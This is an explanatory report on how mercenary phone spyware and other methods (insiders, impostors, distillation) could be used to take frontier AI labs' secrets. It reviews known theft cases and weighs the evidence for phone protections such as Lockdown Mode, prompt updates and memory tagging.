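The laptop belonged to CircleCI, so a ban on personal devices would not have prevented this breach. Requiring two factors for the engineer's login did not prevent it either. CircleCI declined to blame the engineer, writing that "a security incident is a systems failure". It cut the number of people with access to its live systems, added login checks for those who kept access, and planned to make permissions expire sooner.

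### How a phone differs from those computers

Both companies lost data because an employee's computer had access to, or stored passwords for, far more than that employee's own files. Engineers run servers and write code on computers, but few would do either on a phone, and many companies do not allow it. Phones also isolate apps from one another more strictly than most computers do, which is one reason phone spyware is so expensive. An infected phone would therefore normally give an attacker less access to a company's systems than the engineers' computers did.

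The gap between phones and computers is narrower for passwords. LastPass customers can open their vaults in a mobile app, and people who use any password manager on both devices may have the same passwords on each. If a company bans work vaults on home computers but allows them on personal phones, spyware on those phones could still expose the passwords.

Phones reveal more about a person than laptops do. An engineer may leave a laptop on a desk after work but carry a phone to dinner, medical appointments and parties with former colleagues. The LastPass and CircleCI breaches are good evidence that attackers can steal a company's most sensitive data by compromising one employee. They are only an analogy for phones, because neither company reported that the attackers used mercenary spyware, and neither breach involved listening to anyone.

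### How much would a phone add?

The case for treating phones as a serious way into a company rests partly on how much spyware can collect. Shaheen and colleagues at the law firm Holland & Knight advise companies to treat phones as critical equipment in their security planning, and warn that a single infected phone can create significant legal exposure, even if it belongs to the employee. Their evidence is Google's list of what DarkSword can take, which shows what an attacker could collect but not whether companies have lost secrets this way. The firm also advises clients on data breaches, so it has a commercial interest in clients taking the risk seriously.

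Spyware on a phone would probably help an attacker steal model weights mainly through reconnaissance and pressure on staff, because the weights stay on servers. This fits the known uses of mercenary spyware, which governments have mostly used to watch people, and RAND's experts worried most about approaches to staff. Spyware could expose research insights more directly, since someone who records a research meeting may already have the training method they wanted.

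The most sceptical position is that spyware adds little to cheaper methods. RAND's experts judged several of these feasible even for the weakest attackers (by RAND's definition, roughly one person with a few days and up to $1,000), including tricking employees, finding exposed passwords and learning from former staff. Looking at screens is also cheap. In experiments at 46 companies in 2016, testers captured sensitive information by sight in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. By comparison, the leaked Intellexa offer works out at €80,000 per infection.

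These cheap methods can't collect everything that spyware on a phone can. The testers counted any sensitive information they could see, and a training recipe is much harder to find on a screen than a customer's name. A former employee's knowledge starts to go out of date the day they leave, while an attacker with spyware can follow a project as it develops. Cheap methods also often require someone to be nearby, so a foreign government would have to send an agent to San Francisco and risk an arrest.

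RAND's experts disagreed about whether soundproofed rooms and other advanced physical protections were worth the cost. Some with backgrounds in traditional cybersecurity doubted it, while most of those from the intelligence world considered such protections essential against states. Views on phones may divide the same way, because people who have run surveillance operations may have seen many more secrets stolen through microphones than people who have investigated network break-ins.

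The price comparison also depends on whether the government already has spyware. €8 million is a lot to spend on a first system just to steal one training method, when an indiscreet researcher might explain the idea in conversation. But a government that bought its system years ago to watch its critics, and has infections left on its contract, would pay almost nothing extra to try to infect a researcher's phone.

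## How have AI companies' secrets been sought or taken so far?

The known attempts to take AI companies' secrets relied on insiders and impersonation rather than hacked phones. One employee copied files, another allegedly hid a microphone, and impostors tried to collect passwords. No public case involves the theft of a frontier model's weights from a lab or the confirmed use of mercenary spyware. The closest to a spyware case is the disputed NICKNAME report.

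### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft is by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to evidence at his trial, he took more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his own Google cloud account. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that, while working at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own AI company and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files onto his personal computer.

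Prosecutors said the files described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Some were allegedly chip blueprints. The files covered how to build the machines that train a model, so they were closer to algorithmic insights than to weights. A buyer would still have needed chips, engineers and a lot of money to use them.

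In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced that he had stolen the material for the benefit of China. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as the charge requires. The seven theft convictions stand, though MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. Some news reports from October and December mention the espionage verdict but not its reversal.

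On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Miller (2026), writing for MLex, reports that Ding also received two years of supervised release and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Business Today (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. In October the US government sanctioned Ding's company under a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. It also sanctioned the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus, two of its funds and a partnership that one of those funds owns.

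The case therefore proves that an employee stole Google's AI secrets while building a business in China, but not that he did so for the Chinese state. It also shows that an insider may need little skill. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Ding kept copying files for almost a year. A government that can recruit someone in his position has less reason to buy spyware.

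### The recording device at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's press release, says someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. The device's contents were encrypted. On 9 October the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025.

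Prosecutors say security cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not allowed to enter it. On 5 October, after OpenAI had found the device, he allegedly went in and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag left in another room and found his wallet, his ID and a similar recorder. The FBI also says he used his wife's AI chatbot to work out how to plant a device, and that the family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*).

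ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials described the device as an effort to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology. Alfozan is charged with only one count of intercepting oral communications and has pleaded not guilty. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) reports that a court released him on a $1 million bond in late November and that prosecutors want the release revoked. They have not charged him with acting for a foreign government, and his lawyer says they have acknowledged finding no new evidence that he did so or that he stole trade secrets. Prosecutors did find hundreds of audio files on his computer, and say that what he meant to do with them "remains under investigation".

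In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers argue that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. Such controls would help against someone like Ding, who took files from his employer's network. The OpenAI case less clearly supports them because, if the allegations are right, Alfozan entered a room he was already barred from.

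A recorder behind a television collects much the same information as spyware on the phone of an executive in the room, but it leaves more evidence. Whoever planted the recorder had to walk past cameras, leave it where a colleague could find it, and probably come back for it. If an infected phone had picked up the same meetings, OpenAI would have had no recorder or footage, and prosecutors would probably have had nobody to charge.

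### Impostors and false applicants

In October 2026 the security company Proofpoint described a group of suspected Chinese hackers who had posed as an Anthropic employee and as a former White House official. They were trying to steal the logins of AI policy experts, according to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026). Proofpoint's judgement that the group is "China-aligned" has not been tested in court.

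This campaign used Anthropic's name to lure people who worked on policy. Their accounts are unlikely to contain a training recipe, but they could contain correspondence with people at the labs. A message sent from a real expert's account would also be much more convincing than one from an invented Anthropic employee. A fake login page is an alternative to one-click spyware for getting into someone's email, and both depend on a believable message. The page costs almost nothing, whereas the exploit chain for the spyware can cost millions, but the spyware also takes everything else on the phone.

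Anthropic's securities filing, prepared for its planned stock market listing, describes other impostors who applied for jobs under false identities. An impostor who was hired would get a laptop, access to the work chat and invitations to meetings, and would look like any other employee while using them. But applications are only attempts, and companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the disclosure is better evidence that the problem exists than that it is large.

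### Reaching systems from outside

The intrusion closest to what spyware could achieve happened at OpenAI in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. An attacker with spyware on a researcher's phone could expect roughly the same access if the researcher reads work chat on it, seeing discussions of methods but not model weights.

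OpenAI told its employees and board about the hack in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. Executives saw no need to tell them because the hacker had taken no customer data and, they believed, had no ties to a foreign government. A newspaper revealed the hack more than a year later. A lab that discovered spyware on an employee's phone might well keep it private for similar reasons, particularly if it could not tell what the spyware had taken.

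In April 2026, outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered the model only to selected partners through Project Glasswing, which the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* describes as a cybersecurity initiative. Unauthorised use of a model is a smaller loss than theft of its weights, because the model still runs on servers that the developer or its partners control. They can watch what people do with it and shut them out, whereas nobody can recall a copied weights file. Unauthorised users can still do harm before they are shut out if the developer thought the model too risky for general release.

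Developers can also copy some of a strong model's abilities through ordinary use, by asking it large numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. This is called distillation. Early in 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models on an "industrial scale", according to the newsletter Natural 20. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios took up the complaint that spring, condemning foreign developers for "systemically extracting and copying the innovations of American industry".

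These are accusations by a competitor and by a government that regards China as a rival. The label "espionage" is also debatable, because distillation uses answers that the model gives to anyone with an account, even if the account breaks the provider's rules. Distillation still gives a would-be thief a real alternative to stealing weights. It produces an imitation rather than the model itself, but it doesn't require an insider or a hacked phone.

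### Following and befriending employees

On 2 December 2026 The New York Times published an investigation into spying on AI companies, based on court records and more than 20 interviews with company employees, former law enforcement officials and security experts. According to a summary by the Indian news agency IANS, the newspaper found that foreign spies were targeting the leading companies more often and more aggressively, and that the threat came "not just from China" but also from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors.

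An engineer in Google's AI division told the newspaper about a woman who approached him in a New York gym earlier in the year. She claimed to come from a small Californian town near where he had grown up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He thought something "felt off" and reported her. He was later told that she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account. A member of Google's security team estimated that such suspected incidents had nearly doubled in a year.

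That estimate is uncertain because it is one person's impression of suspected cases. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all advised staff about such approaches this year, and employees who have just been warned about spies will report more suspected spies, including some people who are only being friendly.

A US agency and a private intelligence company also say that spies target technology companies, but they add no specific cases. The US National Security Agency said in December that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies, according to *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). The head of Strider, a company that sells intelligence about state-backed threats, told reporters that spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries, according to Constantin.

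The most detailed public allegation of a state following technology workers concerns Palantir, a defence company that uses AI in its software but does not train frontier models. On 18 November 2026, federal prosecutors announced charges against Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian. According to *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley*, an opinion article in Newsweek (Durns, 2026), the FBI says the Russian government recruited, directed and paid him. He allegedly followed employees home, one for nearly 30 miles, and tried to photograph their screens in coffee shops. Agents recovered a notebook with ten handwritten addresses and an assessment of the employees' strengths and weaknesses.

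D'iu's handlers also allegedly told him to leave his laptop at chosen places near the company, so that they could connect to it remotely and try to collect information from employees nearby. If the charges are true, a state with skilled hackers thought it worth sending a man to California to get close to employees and their devices. Spyware would have avoided the risk of sending someone in person. Perhaps his handlers had no working way into those employees' phones, or perhaps they wanted things they could not get from a phone. They may also have used both methods, with only D'iu getting caught.

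### The cases by route and asset

The table leaves out the general warnings and the approach in the gym, where it is unclear what the woman wanted.

| Case | Route | Asset | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Insider copied files | Insights (data centres and chips) | Theft proved, under appeal; espionage counts overturned |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Intrusion into internal messaging | Insights | Reported by the press |
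| Anthropic, by early 2026 | Distillation | Access to a model | Alleged by Anthropic |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Contractor's access | Access to a model | Reported by the press |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Hidden recorder, allegedly an insider's | Insights (conversations) | Charged; not-guilty plea |
| AI policy experts, reported October 2026 | Impersonation | People's accounts | Alleged by Proofpoint |
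| Anthropic, disclosed 2026 | Job applicants with false identities | Unclear | Described by Anthropic |
| Palantir, 2026 | Surveillance of employees | Information from employees and their devices | Charged |

None of the cases in the table involves model weights. Weights have leaked before, but from people who were allowed to have them. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online soon after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. Neither model was the most capable available at the time.

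Only Ding's case has led to a conviction. No court has found a foreign government responsible for any of these cases, although officials and security companies suspect foreign governments were behind several. The New York Times' list of suspects includes Gulf states, which makes the spyware market somewhat more relevant. The United Arab Emirates, for example, appears to have bought phone spyware from several vendors. But Alfozan's is the only public lab case with any link to the Gulf, and prosecutors have not accused him of working for Saudi Arabia.

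### What known cases can and cannot reveal

The table lists cases that someone detected and then made public. Some methods are much more likely than others to be both detected and disclosed, so the table doesn't show which methods are used most often.

Insiders leave a lot of evidence. They copy files over a network that their employer owns and can search, and they live where the police can arrest them. A trial then puts the evidence on the public record, and almost everything known about Ding comes from his prosecution. A spyware operator, by contrast, is usually abroad, and the lab may never learn that a phone was infected.

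The public record could easily show insider theft but no spyware even if both were equally common. Suppose, as a guess, that each insider theft has a 50% chance of becoming public and each spyware attack a 20% chance, and that the cases are independent. If there had been three of each, the chance that none of the insider thefts became public would be 0.5³, or about 13%, and the chance that none of the spyware attacks did would be 0.8³, or about 51%. With ten spyware attacks, the chance that none became public would fall to about 11%.

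Official counts have a similar weakness even where reporting is compulsory. The US agency that protects defence contractors' secrets received about 32,000 reports of suspicious contacts in one year and just over 22,000 in the next, but the number of incidents in which it concluded that foreigners had sought sensitive information or technology rose from about 2,700 to 2,900. Someone who saw only the report totals would think that spying had declined. There is no comparable public count for AI companies.

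The number of prosecutions also depends on how many people the government assigns to them. The Justice and Commerce departments set up a strike force in 2023 to combat technology theft, and it had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. The Trump administration later disbanded it, according to six people who spoke to The New York Times. A White House official replied that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions". In November 2026, the Justice Department announced a new task force on the misuse of advanced AI. If prosecutors bring fewer cases, insider theft will seem to have declined even if it has not.

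The known cases are more useful as evidence that people want AI companies' secrets. People have gone to considerable trouble to obtain the kinds of information that spyware collects, including conversations, internal documents and logins, and Ding went to prison for it. That makes it more plausible that a government with spyware would use it against a lab. But the cases also suggest that cheaper methods often work, so a government is less likely to need spyware.

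There is no evidence of spyware in any of these cases, but it could have played a part in a case that investigators know only from its later stages. An impostor who knows whom a target trusts, or a stranger who knows where an engineer grew up, might have learned it from a phone, though they could as easily have learned it from LinkedIn. Investigators who start with a suspicious email or a meeting in a gym may never examine the phone.

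## Which protections for phones have held up?

The evidence that phone makers' protections work against mercenary spyware varies greatly in quality. A maker's claim about its own product is the weakest evidence. An absence of known failures is somewhat better, although its value depends on how many targets used the protection and how many infections anyone would have noticed. An attack kit that stops when it encounters the protection is stronger evidence, because real attackers built the kit. The best evidence is a recorded attack that the protection blocked.

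### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, which Apple introduced in 2022, is an optional iPhone setting that turns off features spyware has often exploited. Adorno (2026), in *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode*, lists what users lose. The phone blocks most types of message attachment and shows no link previews. It rejects FaceTime calls from anyone the user has not called in the past 30 days, along with invitations to Apple services. Some web technologies stop working, and the user has to unlock the phone before connecting it to a computer. Most of these restrictions give a stranger fewer ways to make the phone process data they have prepared.

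The best evidence for Lockdown Mode comes from Citizen Lab. In April 2023 it described a zero-click attack that customers of NSO's Pegasus spyware had begun using the previous autumn. For a short time, people with Lockdown Mode on saw a warning when someone tried the attack on their phones. Citizen Lab thought NSO might later have found a way to suppress the warning, but it knew of no phone in Lockdown Mode that the attack had infected. That September, Citizen Lab reported another Pegasus zero-click attack and said Lockdown Mode would have blocked it, which Apple's security team confirmed.

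More recently, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Coruna, the second-hand iPhone attack kit, stops if the phone is in Lockdown Mode. MacRumors' *This iOS Exploit Kit Has 23 Attacks* took this as a sign that the setting was working. It did protect users, since a phone that Coruna skipped was as safe from it as one it had failed to infect.

Coruna may avoid Lockdown Mode even though its exploits could beat it. The kit also stops if the user is in private browsing, which mainly keeps the browser from saving a history and is no serious barrier to an exploit. Its developers may have wanted to avoid cautious people, who are more likely to notice something odd and take their phone to an investigator. Or the exploits may fail in Lockdown Mode. Google does not say which explanation is right, and whoever has the kit could remove the check.

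Google also recommends Lockdown Mode against DarkSword for people who cannot update. It should help, because DarkSword entered through flaws in the part of the browser that speeds up websites by compiling their code as it runs, and Lockdown Mode turns that part off. But Google does not describe any case of DarkSword being used against a phone in Lockdown Mode.

Apple told TechCrunch on 27 March 2026 that it was not aware of mercenary spyware compromising any device with Lockdown Mode on, according to *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026). In August, Citizen Lab wrote that Apple had yet to see such a case. The strength of this evidence depends on how many targets use Lockdown Mode, which Apple has not published. Suppose that one target in twenty uses it and that it has no effect on the risk of infection. The chance that 20 known infections would all be on phones without it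 is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so a clean record would be weak evidence that it works. With 100 known infections, the chance falls to 0.6%, and a clean record would be strong evidence.

On 3 November 2026 the research team Calif posted a video of an iPhone 18 Pro that it had jailbroken, or freed from Apple's software restrictions, while Lockdown Mode was on. The attack began with a malicious PDF sent over AirDrop, Apple's system for sharing files with nearby devices. MacRumors' *iPhone Jailbreak Gets Past Lockdown Mode and Survives an Update* (2026) reports that the jailbreak appeared to survive an update to iOS 27.2.

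Calif released a video of the jailbreak without technical details. That is too little evidence for Adorno to call it the first confirmation that Lockdown Mode can be fooled, or for the equally firm headline of AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026). MacTrast pointed out that such videos are easy to fake and that the jailbreak could have been in place before the recording began. Even if the video is genuine, the user had to accept the file, so this was not a zero-click attack. It also doesn't contradict Apple's statement, which is about mercenary spyware. But it is a reason to think that Lockdown Mode makes attacks more expensive without guaranteeing protection.

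In *iPhone Lockdown Mode*, Espósito (2026) tells readers that they are probably not targets of the attacks Lockdown Mode protects against, which is true of most people. Adorno lists leaders of sensitive companies among the people who might need it, and a senior researcher at a frontier lab might need it for similar reasons. That researcher would have to put up with missing attachments, blocked calls and some broken websites. Users can exempt websites they trust, but attackers often hide their code on trusted websites, so each exemption weakens the protection.

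### Prompt updates

Coruna worked on iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1, so its later users could reach only people who had not updated. Earlier, updating would not have protected against at least one of Coruna's flaws, which attackers exploited before Apple fixed it in January 2024.

Google Threat Intelligence Group first saw DarkSword in early November 2025, less than two months after iOS 26 came out. Google found that it attacked iOS 18.4 to 18.7, so people who had already moved to iOS 26 were outside the known range. iVerify had no evidence of anyone using the same flaws and techniques against iOS 26, but could not rule it out. People who had stayed on iOS 18 were less safe, even with every update installed, because three of the six flaws were zero-days.

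Apple usually expects people to update if their phones can run a newer system. After DarkSword, it also released fixes for iOS 18 on newer iPhones, a step that PCMag and Dark Reading called rare or unprecedented in headlines collected on iVerify's *DarkSword* page. A lab that lets staff stay on an old system to avoid disruption cannot count on Apple doing this again.

In October 2026 iVerify described P7 DarkSword, a new spyware variant that affects iPhones without the latest fixes (Mendes, 2026, *Researchers uncover new DarkSword spyware variant affecting unpatched iPhones*). It had found P7 in August on a bank employee's iPhone (Schwarzenbach, 2026, *Gefahr für iPhones*). P7 exploits no new flaws, so it adds no risk for people who have updated their phones. It is worse for people who have not, because attackers have changed the software they install after they get in. That software can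 take saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallet data and accept remote commands (Jungco, 2026, *New DarkSword iPhone Variant Steals Keychain, Wallet Data*).

A second variant, PROV2, would be more worrying if the report of it is right. EconoTimes' *Code Analysis Finds DarkSword-PROV2 Paths in Two iOS Ranges* (2026) says that it has routes into iOS 18.6 to 18.7.2 and 26.0 to 26.1. Apple had already fixed two of DarkSword's original flaws in 18.7.2 and 26.1, so a kit that works on those versions must have replaced part of the chain. The article is thin evidence for a technical claim, and the kit is advertised as compatible with iOS 13 onward, which goes well beyond what the analysis found. Anyone on iOS 26.2 or later would be outside both ranges.

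On 4 November 2026, the security company Sekoia described another case, in which attackers had tampered with or copied websites in the United States, Ukraine, the Czech Republic and Bulgaria, including the site of an American trade association. The sites attacked visitors' phones without any further action from the visitor. Sekoia attributes the campaign, with moderate to high confidence, to a group widely linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The company says that makers had fixed every flaw the attackers used before the campaign began and that phones running the latest system were safe.

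Installing every update may not protect an older phone. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* describes an attack that used two flaws in iOS 16, one of which does not seem to appear in Apple's lists of fixes for iOS 16.7. Someone with an old iPhone could have installed every available update and still had that flaw. Android owners have a similar problem, because update schedules vary by manufacturer and mobile carrier, and older phones cannot always run newer versions.

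These cases make installing updates promptly the best-supported protection against second-hand kits. Updating takes a few minutes and sometimes requires a new phone. It does not protect against a government with a fresh zero-day until the maker finds the flaw and releases a fix.

### Memory Integrity Enforcement

Google classes four of DarkSword's six flaws as memory corruption. Apple has built a defence against such flaws, called Memory Integrity Enforcement, into its new phones since the iPhone 17, released in September 2025. The phone attaches a hidden tag to each block of memory, and a program can use a block only with the matching tag. If an attacker tricks the program into using the wrong block, the tags usually differ and the phone shuts the program down.

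There are sixteen possible tags, so a blind guess succeeds about 6% of the time, and two in a row about 0.4% of the time. A wrong guess also causes a crash, which may leave evidence.

Apple said at the launch that its own researchers had tried and failed to adapt earlier exploit chains to the new defence. The claim is fairly specific, but it comes from the company that made the defence. Coruna and the DarkSword chain that Google analysed are not evidence for or against it, because they attack versions of iOS that the iPhone 17 has never run.

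Outside researchers have since bypassed Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), and Apple responded with an iOS update, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update*. Calif's video, if genuine, would show another bypass, since the iPhone 18 Pro also has MIE. There seems to be no public case of mercenary spyware bypassing it.

Attackers can also go around a strong defence. DarkSword's developers wrote the whole kit in JavaScript, the language of web pages, so they did not have to break the iPhone's block on unapproved programs. Others could similarly get around the memory protection by looking for flaws that do not involve corrupting memory. Still, that protection is always on and requires only a recent phone, so a lab that buys its staff phones has little reason to choose older ones.

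### Android's Advanced Protection

Google introduced Advanced Protection for Android 16 in 2025. This single setting blocks apps from unknown sources, refuses connections to old 2G networks and turns off the part of Chrome that speeds up JavaScript. It also restarts a phone that has stayed locked for three days, and uses memory tagging if the phone's chip supports it.

The case for Android's Advanced Protection rests mostly on its design. Several of its restrictions resemble those of Lockdown Mode, which has a better record, and it hardens Chrome, which the attackers in Sekoia's Android case used to get in. But there seems to be no public report of it stopping a spyware attack or of an attack getting past it. The lack of reported failures is weak evidence for a setting this new, especially since investigators have examined many more iPhones than Android phones for this kind of spyware.

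The main drawbacks for users are slower websites and the loss of apps from outside the official stores. Google also announced a logging feature that keeps encrypted copies of a phone's activity records online, where spyware on the phone cannot delete them. This could make an attack much easier to investigate, though it would not stop one.

### Regular restarts

Restarting a phone is free, takes a minute and appears to have removed Predator from Teixeira Cândido's iPhone in Angola. Besides the risk of reinfection, the main weakness of restarting is that some attackers do not need lasting access to the phone.

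The suspected Russian group that used DarkSword infected phones with software that Google calls GHOSTBLADE. It copies messages, saved passwords, location history, notes and calendars and sends them to the attacker, but does not run continuously. The software in the campaign Sekoia reported also left nothing installed. On iPhones it took either all the phone's data or just cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in to websites. Sekoia thinks the attackers may have used the cookies to get into webmail. Restarting the phone that evening would not have protected the data, because the attackers had already copied it.

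Daily restarts therefore do much less against the theft of a single document or password than against long surveillance.

### Threat notifications

A threat notification can shorten an ongoing attack or prompt the target to protect the phone before the next attempt, but it doesn't block an attack.

Since August 2026, Apple's alerts have appeared on the iPhone's Lock Screen and in Settings. Apple also sends an email and displays a banner on the user's account page. Previously, according to 9to5Mac, the alerts came by email and iMessage, with the same banner. Those messages were easy to overlook or mistake for a scam.

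The August round of alerts went to people in 110 countries, and the round that autumn went to people in 99. John Scott-Railton described the scale and geographic spread of public posts about the August alerts as "unprecedented", though Citizen Lab's headline applies the word to the number of users warned. He took the posts as a clear sign of "something bigger". He may be right, but more people would also post if the alerts were harder to miss. In November he told Smalley that the redesigned alerts seemed to be working, judging by how many targets had come forward, which supports the explanation that more people noticed them.

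Freedom of the Press Foundation's *In apparent spike, Apple alerts wave of users to mercenary spyware* is right to call the spike "apparent". The number of countries doesn't show whether Apple warned more people, because its rounds in April and July 2024 had already reached 92 and 98 countries, and a round could cover more countries while reaching fewer people. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks Apple should publish threat reports, according to PhoneArena's *Did you know Apple issues spyware threat alerts to high-risk users?* Even a count of the people warned in each round would help show whether warnings have increased.

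Apple's alerts have identified real attacks. Amnesty International says forensic checks have confirmed spyware on many recipients' phones, in countries including India, Serbia, Jordan and Armenia. But Apple says it can never be absolutely certain, and outsiders cannot tell how many alerts are mistaken or how many attacks Apple misses. iVerify found that Apple did not warn the owners of phones infected with Coruna or DarkSword, which suggests that Apple misses quite a few. An employer also cannot learn from an alert who was behind the attack or whether it succeeded.

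### What to do after an alert

Recipients first need to check that the alert is genuine, since a fake one could trick a worried person into opening a malicious link. Apple says its alerts never ask the user to click a link, open a file, install an app or profile, or give a password or verification code. A genuine alert also appears at the top of the user's Apple account page after they sign in.

Apple recommends that people who receive its threat notifications turn on Lockdown Mode and get expert help, for example from Access Now's Digital Security Helpline, which operates around the clock. In August, helpline staff published a guide for recipients, *Apple threat notifications and spyware* (Bennani and Barrueto, 2026). However, Access Now describes the helpline as support for activists, and Amnesty International's Security Lab offers its examinations to human rights defenders at risk. An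 engineer at a wealthy AI company may not qualify for either, so the company would do well to arrange for its own examiner in advance.

Erasing a phone after an alert may destroy the only evidence of what happened, though it is the natural reaction and may even be standard procedure for a company's IT staff. It deletes the logs, the leftover files and perhaps the message that delivered the attack, which an examiner could use to establish whether the attack succeeded and when it began. If these traces go back only a few days, the lab has a few days of conversations to worry about. Without them, it may have to assume that someone has been listening for months.

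The evidence can disappear even if nobody erases the phone. Google found that two of the programs installed through DarkSword delete crash reports, and one of them does so repeatedly. Any remaining traces are therefore worth copying early. The message that delivered the attack can also help the lab find other employees who received similar messages.

Following Apple's advice to turn on Lockdown Mode restarts the phone, which can destroy evidence along with the spyware. For a journalist whose sources are in danger, cutting off the attacker immediately may well matter more than preserving evidence. A lab can often supply a spare phone, so its employee could stop using the suspect one, keep it away from conversations, and call an examiner from another device before restarting, updating or erasing anything. The delay should be short, because the spyware can collect data for as long as it runs.

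### Phone-monitoring products

Several companies sell software that checks employees' phones for signs of spyware. iVerify says in its *DarkSword Executive Summary* that its product detects remote zero-click exploitation. It also warns that the danger now extends to any employee with an unpatched phone and access to company systems. The warning is fair, but it also greatly enlarges the market for iVerify's product.

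Outside evidence confirms that iVerify finds real attacks. It came across the DarkSword exploit chain on a malicious website, and Google's researchers already knew of the chain and had reported it to Apple. Google thanks iVerify and Lookout, another phone security company, as partners in its report. This is good evidence that iVerify's researchers are skilled, but it doesn't show whether the product would detect an infection on an employee's phone.

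Finding P7 on the bank employee's iPhone is closer to what an AI lab would be paying for. But only iVerify has reported on that examination, and one detection doesn't show how many infected phones the product misses. In a proper test, an independent laboratory would run the product on a mix of infected and uninfected phones and publish how many it classified correctly. No such test appears to be public, perhaps because few laboratories have working samples of current spyware.

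Apple prevents iPhone apps, including monitoring software, from looking inside other apps, so iVerify relies partly on crash logs, which some spyware deletes. A logged crash may also have an innocent cause, as Apple says of the NICKNAME crashes that iVerify thought were probably attacks. A lab that buys such a product needs someone who can judge its alarms, and employees have to accept that a company will collect technical data from a phone they may also use privately.

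### The protections compared

| Protection | Best evidence | Known limits | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown Mode | Phones warned of a Pegasus attack in 2022, with no known infections; Coruna gives up | Calif's unconfirmed video; unknown number of users | Blocked attachments and calls; some broken websites |
| Prompt updates | Coruna and Sekoia's attackers relied on flaws already fixed in the latest iOS | No help against a new zero-day; old phones lose support | Minutes per update; sometimes a new phone |
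| Memory Integrity Enforcement | Apple's own tests; no known spyware bypass | Researchers have got past it | None beyond a recent iPhone |
| Android's Advanced Protection | Design similar to Lockdown Mode | No public record against spyware | Fewer apps; slower websites |
| Regular restarts | Appears to have removed Predator in Angola | Reinfection; quick thefts; lost evidence | About a minute |
| Threat notifications | Forensic checks confirmed many infections | Can arrive late; miss some attacks | None until an alert arrives |
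| Phone-monitoring products | iVerify found P7 on a bank employee's phone | No public independent test; spyware can delete logs | Subscription; some loss of privacy |

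## What can an AI lab do to limit the damage?

A large AI lab should assume that spyware will eventually infect an employee's phone, and should make sure that an attacker can get little from that phone alone. Updates and Lockdown Mode make an infection less likely but can't rule it out. Attackers once used four zero-days to put spyware on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. RAND (2024) cites the case as a sign that even companies that take security very seriously are vulnerable to such attacks. It does not name the attackers, who may have built the spyware themselves rather than bought it.

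RAND also wants labs to have independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It recommends two layers against criminals and insiders, four against most state hackers, and eight against the most capable states. If each layer had a 10% chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, an attacker would get through two layers 1% of the time and four layers 0.01% of the time. But a saved password and a login approval on the same phone would fail together, so a lab should count them as one layer.

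### Five levels of protection

RAND sorts attackers into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. Each security level (SL) is the protection a lab needs against the class with the same number, so SL3 should stop OC3 attackers. The table gives examples of what each level adds.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation | Added for weights | Added for insights |
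|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Two-factor logins; access records | Intrusion detection |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Storage only on servers; hardware login keys | Informal need-to-know sharing |
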